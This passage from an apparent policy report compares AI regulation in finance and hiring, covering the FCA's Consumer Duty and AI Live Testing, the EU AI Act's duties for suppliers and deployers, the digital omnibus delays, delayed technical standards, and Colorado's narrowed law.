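The FCA received 67 responses when it proposed its testing scheme. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that a few respondents blamed the phrase "reasonable steps" for slowing decisions. Managers feared personal consequences, and one firm described an expectation that AI should be almost perfect even where it already outperformed people. This fear partly shows that the regime works, because it gives someone a reason to ask awkward questions before a release. But it also favours leaving things as they are, because the regulator can examine a manager's decision to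 approve a faulty chatbot, while long telephone queues may harm just as many customers without anyone having approved them.

### From a general duty to a test and a record

Suppose a customer writes to her bank's chatbot, "They've cut my shifts, can I leave the card this month?" The chatbot correctly explains how to change a payment date but doesn't mention that the bank could offer her a repayment plan. She misses the payment, pays a fee and damages her credit record. The chatbot's answer would have passed an accuracy test because nothing in it was false. The bank could use the Duty to design a more useful test as follows.

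| Stage | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| Duty | Avoid foreseeable harm and provide support that meets customers' needs |
| Specific harm | A customer hints at money trouble and gets a routine answer |
| Test before release | Staff write 300 varied chats containing such hints; an answer passes only if it mentions the help available and offers a person |
| Check after release | Each month, staff read the chats of customers who missed a payment soon afterwards |
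| Record | The model version, the questions, every failure, and the reasons for releasing or delaying |
| Responsible person | The senior manager for customer service, who sees the failures as well as the total and can withdraw the chatbot |

The check after release is easier for a bank than for a shop, because the bank can see whether the customer missed the payment. The bank can also find this fault faster by reading the chats that came before missed payments than by reading chats at random, though this won't find customers who paid by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere.

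### AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps firms test AI in real use. Under AI Live Testing, firms work with the FCA's regulatory and technical staff to develop, assess and deploy their systems (FCA, *FS25/5*, 2025). FCA (2026) announced the second group of firms and listed the first. The FCA's technical partner for the testing is Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing and assurance of AI. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* describes the first group's uses of AI.

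| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Start | Planned for October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Uses include | Resolving debts, financial advice, handling complaints, helping people decide what to spend | Support for investors, explaining credit scores, payments made by AI agents, detecting money laundering, identity checks |

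Not all of these systems are large language models. Some use small language models, and others combine learned models with explicit rules.

Before release, a firm works with the FCA and Advai on how to assess the system, manage its risks and monitor it once customers are using it. One method they are exploring is "output-driven validation", which means judging a system by its results. Some respondents to the FCA's proposal argued that consistently good results might be sufficient assurance even when nobody can explain each step inside the model. The method suits language models, whose workings a bank usually cannot inspect, but it depends on measuring the right results for long enough.

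A live trial can provide evidence that a laboratory test cannot. Suppose a bank randomly sends 2,000 customers with signs of money trouble to its chatbot and another 2,000 to staff. If 160 of the first group (8%) and 120 of the second (6%) miss their next payment, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The bank would then know that the chatbot was doing worse, even if every answer had passed laboratory tests. Some customers would have been harmed during the trial, so the bank should start with fewer people, review the results as they arrive and be ready to stop. A trial lasting months would reveal less about pensions advice, because a bad recommendation may not hurt the customer for 20 years.

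Many respondents wanted testing to give them "regulatory comfort", perhaps through individual guidance, and wanted the FCA to keep testing separate from ordinary supervision. Both requests are understandable, but a customer harmed during a trial needs the same protection as any other customer, and reassuring one bank can look like approving its product.

Testing of the second group should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether it has prevented any harm. The FCA chose the participants from firms that applied, so their results may be better than those of other firms. Singapore's assurance pilot produced no figures on faults found only in live use. The FCA's report would be most useful if it included the number of such faults and what the firms did about them.

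### The October 2026 paper

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry, and its testing programmes. The paper is meant to help firms apply existing rules. A summary by Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision to follow, and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and be ready to show evidence.

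The criticisms concern oversight more than the technology. A media alert in Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability, gaps in monitoring and governance that lags behind deployment. A publicist's summary may be starker than the original findings, but firms had described much the same problems to the FCA a year earlier. Many found it hard to design effective governance, and some could not say clearly who was responsible for a model's performance after release.

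Firms told the FCA that they did not know how much testing was enough, or whether 90% accuracy would do where 95% was possible. They also found that a model could behave very differently in use than in tests. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance. According to Freshfields (2026), the review calls for a shift from checking a model at release towards monitoring it live for drift, declining performance and unusual results.

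Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, have suggested that keeping overall accountability for an AI system matters more than having a "human in the loop" to review its output. This is reasonable for applications that work at speed. An employee who approves 400 chatbot replies an hour has nine seconds for each and is not really checking them. But accountability at the top does not help a customer who receives a wrong answer that a careful reviewer would have caught, so a bank still needs people to review the most serious cases.

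O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too much on their AI suppliers. In April the FCA had published findings from its work with about 140 firms. The firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). Firms had also complained that suppliers would not or could not disclose known biases and margins of error, and updated large models without telling them. Some firms responded by using only models built in-house. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that uncertainty about who is accountable for a supplier's automated decisions has made others hold back altogether.

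The Consumer Duty still binds the bank when its supplier refuses to answer questions. The bank can test the application from outside with its own customers' questions, and if it cannot test the application adequately, it can avoid using it with customers in difficulty. In July 2026 the government designated the first critical suppliers to the financial system, which brings those companies under closer regulatory oversight. That regime mainly covers failures that could disrupt the financial system, so it will do little about a chatbot that stays online but gives poor advice.

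In November the FCA added a page of expectations for agentic AI, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026) reports that firms must communicate transparently with customers.

### How much certainty firms should get

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It found that firms were largely unclear about how to apply existing rules to AI in practice, and asked the FCA to publish comprehensive guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The regulators rejected the criticism but agreed to provide more guidance, and the October paper followed.

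Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the FCA's paper as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass", in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. But David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

Firms want different kinds of help. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a trade body's response to the Mills Review, reports that some members would like non-binding worked scenarios, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem. The responses to the testing proposal are a weak guide to what banks want, because only 15 of the 67 came from firms the FCA regulates. Many of the rest came from consultancies, technology companies and others, some of which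 would gain from more testing.

The main argument against fixed rules is that they would soon be out of date. According to Latham & Watkins, the FCA has said that its own approach will evolve with the speed, scale and complexity of AI. Rapid change is a good argument against rules on particular models or techniques, but it applies less to rules on what evidence banks must produce. The FCA could require every bank to test its chatbot on customers in difficulty, report the error rate for those customers separately and state how many cases it checked. These requirements would not become obsolete when a new model appeared. Banks would still choose their own methods, but the FCA could compare the results.

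### Whether anyone enforces the duties

A general duty deters firms only if they expect the regulator to enforce it. *AI regulation in financial services* (July 2025), from the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow, still discussed what AI enforcement might look like. It advised firms to examine their suppliers carefully and keep effective oversight of anything AI does.

The closest precedent is an ordinary computer failure at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system run by a supplier, and many customers lost access to their money. In December 2022 the bank was fined £48.65 million by the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. Four months later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure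 the bank supervised the supplier properly. An executive who accepts a chatbot supplier's assurances too readily could face a similar case. But Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, even though the failure was obvious when it happened.

Harm from a chatbot may be much less visible. A guide by the compliance vendor GLACIS quotes the FCA as intending to intervene in "egregious failures that are not dealt with". This gives a bank good reason to find and fix its own faults quickly, but it is less reassuring about small, steady losses. If poor answers led 1,000 customers a month to pay a £12 late fee, the bank would collect £144,000 a year, and no single case would look egregious. Customers cannot sue a bank simply for breaching the Consumer Duty. They can complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but only if they realise the chatbot should have offered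 them help.

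## The EU AI Act: new legal duties for suppliers and deployers

Unlike the FCA's general rules, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies only to AI. It places legal duties on both suppliers (which it calls "providers") and deployers, and these duties depend mainly on what a company uses the AI for. The EU planned to phase in all of them by August 2027, but in July 2026 it adopted amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that postponed the strictest ones. The postponed duties include nearly all of an employer's duties to job applicants whom its software ranks.

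### Four levels of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide from the EU's executive body, sets out four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan | Detailed duties for supplier and deployer |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to disclose the use of AI |
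| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties |

A use can be high-risk either because the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, as in robot-assisted surgery, or because the use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and credit. The Act does not assign large language models a risk level, because one model can serve uses at every level, but their suppliers have separate duties.

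### One model, two uses

Suppose the shop uses the same model for its customer chatbot and for ranking job applicants. In each case it buys a finished application from a supplier.

| | Customer chatbot | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Limited | High |
| Disclosure | The supplier must design the chatbot so that customers know it is AI | The shop must tell applicants that it uses the system |
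| Staff | The shop supports their understanding of AI | The same, plus trained people to oversee the system |
| Monitoring, logs and incident reports | None under the Act | All three |
| Start | Already in force | 2 December 2027 |

Article 50 of the Act sets four disclosure duties, two for suppliers and two for deployers (DLA Piper, 2026). One of the supplier's duties is to make a chatbot identify itself as AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person (Eduverse, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The deployer's duties cover deepfakes, some published text, and systems that read emotions or categorise people by biometric data, so neither applies to an ordinary shop chatbot. But a shop that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is also the supplier, so the duty to make the chatbot identify itself falls on the shop.

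The Act therefore ensures that customers know they are talking to software, but it does not require anyone to check whether the shop's chatbot gives correct refund advice or how it responds to a person in crisis. Consumer law and the law of negligence still apply in both cases. Classifying systems by use is practical because a regulator can tell what an application is for without inspecting how it works, but this approach misses serious harms that arise in uses nobody thought were dangerous.

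The Act lists ranking job applicants as a high-risk use. A tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026). That test is broader than New York City's rule, which depends on how much weight the employer gives the score.

A supplier can argue that a tool on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. It cannot do so if the tool profiles people, as one that ranks applicants does. A supplier that claims the exception must document its assessment and register the tool in an EU database, so outsiders can at least see the claim. In New York, by contrast, an employer that thinks the law does not cover its tool publishes nothing. Under the omnibus, suppliers must still name the exception they rely on in the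 register, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons.

### What a deployer owes for a high-risk use

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the deployer's duties. They might work as follows at the shop.

| Duty | What the shop does with its hiring tool | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | Uses the tool only as the supplier describes | The description may be vague |
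| Human oversight | Gives a recruiter the training, authority and support to overrule the ranking | The recruiter may read only the top of the list |
| Input data | Makes sure the data it controls are relevant and representative | The supplier may control most of the data |
| Monitoring | Watches how the tool works, on the basis of the instructions | The supplier largely decides what to look for |
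| Logs | Keeps those under its control for at least six months | Six months may be too short to show a pattern |
| Informing people | Tells applicants that it uses the tool; tells staff and their representatives before using such a system on them | People learn that the system exists, not how well it works |
| Incidents | Stops using the tool if it appears to present a risk, and reports serious incidents to the supplier and then the authorities | Somebody has to notice |

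The requirement that human overseers have authority is stricter than the usual promise of a "human in the loop". If a recruiter needs a manager's permission to depart from the ranking, the shop has probably not met the requirement.

A "serious incident" includes not only deaths and injuries but also breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool would count. But discrimination in hiring rarely shows up in a single application. Suppose 400 people apply to the shop each year, half of them over 40, and the tool puts 30% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones in its top group. In six months that would be 30 of 100 younger applicants and 20 of 100 older ones, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than 10% of the time. In two years it would be 120 of 400 and 80 of 400, which would happen by chance only about 0.1%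 of the time. A shop that deleted its logs after six months, as the Act generally allows, might never see the problem unless it kept the counts for each age group.

Testing for bias by race or disability requires data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The omnibus now allows suppliers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do, provided they restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. This removes one excuse for not testing. However, the provision does not require deployers, or suppliers of applications that are not high-risk, to test.

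Once these rules apply, anyone significantly affected by a decision will also be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists who they are:

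- public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for any use on the Annex III list except critical infrastructure such as power supply; and
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

A town council that ranks job applicants must do an assessment, but a shop does not have to, even if it uses the same tool on more people. Hiring decisions affect people's livelihoods as much as many loans do, so it is hard to see a principle behind the difference.

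The deployer describes how, when and how often it will use the system. It then identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer, taking into account what the supplier has disclosed. Finally, it explains who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

This list is sensible and starts from the people affected rather than the company's losses, but it asks for descriptions rather than measurements. A council could write that its tool might disadvantage older applicants, name a complaints officer and go ahead without testing anything. No result obliges the deployer to stop. The deployer may also rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on the supplier's assessment, and the omnibus lets it reuse parts of its data-protection assessment. Reuse saves work, but a copied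 assessment may overlook what is different about the new setting.

The deployer sends the results of its impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database. Banks and insurers don't have to publish their assessments, so their customers will probably never see them. A deployer that breaches its duties in Article 26 can be fined up to 3% of turnover, but this fine doesn't cover failing to carry out the impact assessment, for which the Act leaves national governments to set a penalty.

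Researchers disagree more about how far the fundamental rights impact assessment could be extended than about whether it is useful. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, which concerns public bodies, treats the assessment as a minimum that member states may exceed with stricter scrutiny. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

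### When a deployer becomes a supplier

The supplier of a high-risk system has much heavier duties than the deployer. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, document how it works, set up a quality management system and confirm that the system complies before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways another company can take on these duties. The table applies each of the three to the shop.

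| What the shop does | Its position |
|---|---|
| Uses a supplier's ranking tool as sold | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on the tool | Supplier, though a contract may divide the work differently |
| Substantially modifies the tool | Supplier |
| Instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants | Supplier, because it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one |

The last row is easy to overlook. A manager who pastes 80 CVs into the company's AI assistant and asks for the best ten could, on a plain reading of the Act, make her employer the supplier of a high-risk system. Few employers could meet a supplier's duties, so it would be wise to forbid this use and tell staff why.

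The original supplier then has to help the new one. The omnibus clarified that this help includes technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Breaking the duty can now lead to a fine. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by comparison, a buyer's access to such information depended on its contract. The original supplier owes no help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious suppliers will probably put this prohibition in their terms, and a company that ignores it will take on all the duties without a right to assistance.

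The meaning of "substantial modification" is less clear. In general, a change counts if the supplier did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A new logo on the screen would not count, but replacing the underlying model might, and companies that build on language models do this often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, emphasises how often AI systems change. It notes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

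### What model suppliers must give to businesses

Suppliers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027. They must keep technical documentation, including their testing methods and results, and give it on request to the AI Office and to national authorities. They must also give information to businesses that build applications on the model. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), it must let those businesses understand the model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own obligations. Suppliers of open-source models are generally exempt.

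artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* reproduces the minimum contents. They include the tasks the model is for, the uses its supplier allows, how to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. They do not include test results, which only regulators have an express right to see. A business could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without them, but it might have to argue for some time.

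Many deployers also do not benefit directly from this duty. The information goes to the company that builds the chatbot, and a shop that buys the finished product has to get it from that company. Fine-tuning a model seldom changes these roles. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its supplier only in exceptional cases.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model suppliers, evaluate their models, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine suppliers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the supplier's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for suppliers with turnover above €500 million, so a supplier with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

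The omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing many applications whose supplier also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. Under the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI Office officials can enter offices, copy records and order a company to give them access to its system. If the company refuses, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion a year. National authorities remain responsible for a shop's chatbot built on another company's model. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the AI Office has also launched tools for individuals and businesses to report suspected breaches.

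### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, give these dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans; the duty concerning staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model suppliers |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by chatbots; the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
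| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules for the Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, and the impact assessment |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

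In December 2026, the shop's chatbot must identify itself as an AI, but the shop can use AI to rank job applicants without having to meet the duties in Article 26. Anti-discrimination and data-protection laws still apply to the ranking.

The omnibus weakened a duty that already applied, which required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any level of it. A one-hour course might be enough, and nobody would have to check whether staff learned anything from it.

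The delay will last longer than 16 months for some systems. The Annex III rules will not apply to a hiring tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. A supplier that has sold one copy by then can keep selling identical copies. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Language-model applications change so often that the exemption may not last long. But until the Commission explains which changes are significant, a supplier may hesitate to replace an old model with a fairer one, because the improvement could bring its tool under the Act.

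### Late standards

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to test against thresholds that are "appropriate" to the system's purpose, but it sets no figures. European technical standards are supposed to turn such words into procedures and tests that a company can carry out. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough.

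In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The official reasons for postponing the rules included this delay and national governments' delays in setting up their authorities.

The first standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) describes it as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a company's procedures, not whether a hiring tool is accurate or fair. According to the European Parliament, the other standards were still under development in October, so suppliers had a little over a year left and no official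 test to prepare for. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Writing the remaining standards will require judgments about fairness as well as technical choices. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for a job, and past records suggest that 40 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones are qualified. A tool that picks exactly those people makes no errors according to the records, but the older group's impact ratio is 0.5. A tool that picks 30 from each group has a ratio of 1, but it rejects ten younger people whom the records suggest are qualified and accepts ten older people whom they suggest are not. The records may also reflect managers' prejudice. A standard that required either result would impose one view of fairness on employers across the EU.

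Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the draft Act would leave much of the real rule-making to private standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights and in which consumer and civil-rights groups have little influence. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, did contribute to EN 18286 from the beginning, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports. But unlike companies, few charities can afford to send engineers to years of meetings. It would be better if legislators chose between the two hiring tools and left the standards body to specify the sample sizes and the statistics.

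### Colorado's law

Colorado tried to regulate many of the same uses. Its 2024 law covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, explain unfavourable decisions and allow appeals. This was stricter than the EU's law in one respect, because the annual assessment would have applied to a private employer such as the shop. A company that found and corrected its own violation could also use its compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of a defence, which gave these voluntary frameworks some legal weight.

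The law never took effect in that form. It was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new version drops the general duty of care and the annual assessments. It keeps the notices, the explanations of unfavourable decisions, and the chance to correct wrong data and request human review of the result.

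The EU and Colorado both eased their rules after companies complained of cost and uncertainty. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses but kept nearly all of them, while Colorado removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new laws, a rejected applicant in Denver should be able to get an explanation 11 months earlier than one in Paris. But an explanation of one rejection does little to show whether the tool generally gives older people lower scores.

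### Cost, self-assessment and enforcement

Industry's complaint about uncertainty is well founded. According to the omnibus itself, the late standards and missing authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A supplier trying to meet the original deadline would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, pay for tests based on that guess, and perhaps pay again when the standard appeared. British banks had the same difficulty with the FCA's general duties.

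This is an argument for finishing the standards, not for reducing the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She also says the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and bought the EU time. She is right that it left most of the substance alone. Whether the substance is excessive depends on the use. The duties in Article 26 would be absurd for a tool that suggests product names, but an employer that uses software to reject job applicants can reasonably be expected to monitor it and keep a record.

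Critics on the other side object that suppliers mostly assess themselves. Of the uses on the Annex III list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. As with Singapore's pass marks, the supplier of a hiring tool will judge its own product, then sign a declaration that it complies and put it on sale.

The two differences are that the supplier has to keep its documentation for ten years, and that an authority can demand it and fine the supplier if the declaration was wrong. These fines have the same ceiling as the Commission's, 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small and some medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million risks at most €600,000. Both sums exceed the most New York City could collect in a year from an employer that fails to post one bias audit, if each day counts as one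 violation.

Defenders of the Act can fairly say that it provides what Mittelstadt found missing from statements of principle in 2019, namely detailed duties and penalties for ignoring them. But its enforcement is unproven. New York's law also had duties and fines, and researchers knew of no enforcement action in its first two years. Several EU governments were late in setting up the authorities meant to check the declarations. Those authorities will also have to compete with suppliers for staff who can tell a good test of a hiring tool from a bad one.

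Rejected applicants will not depend solely on those authorities. National equality bodies, which enforce discrimination law, will be able to obtain a supplier's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. If a supplier has tested its tool for bias, as the Act will require, the documentation should include the results. Derek Mobley's lawyers asked an American court for Workday's test results and did not get them.
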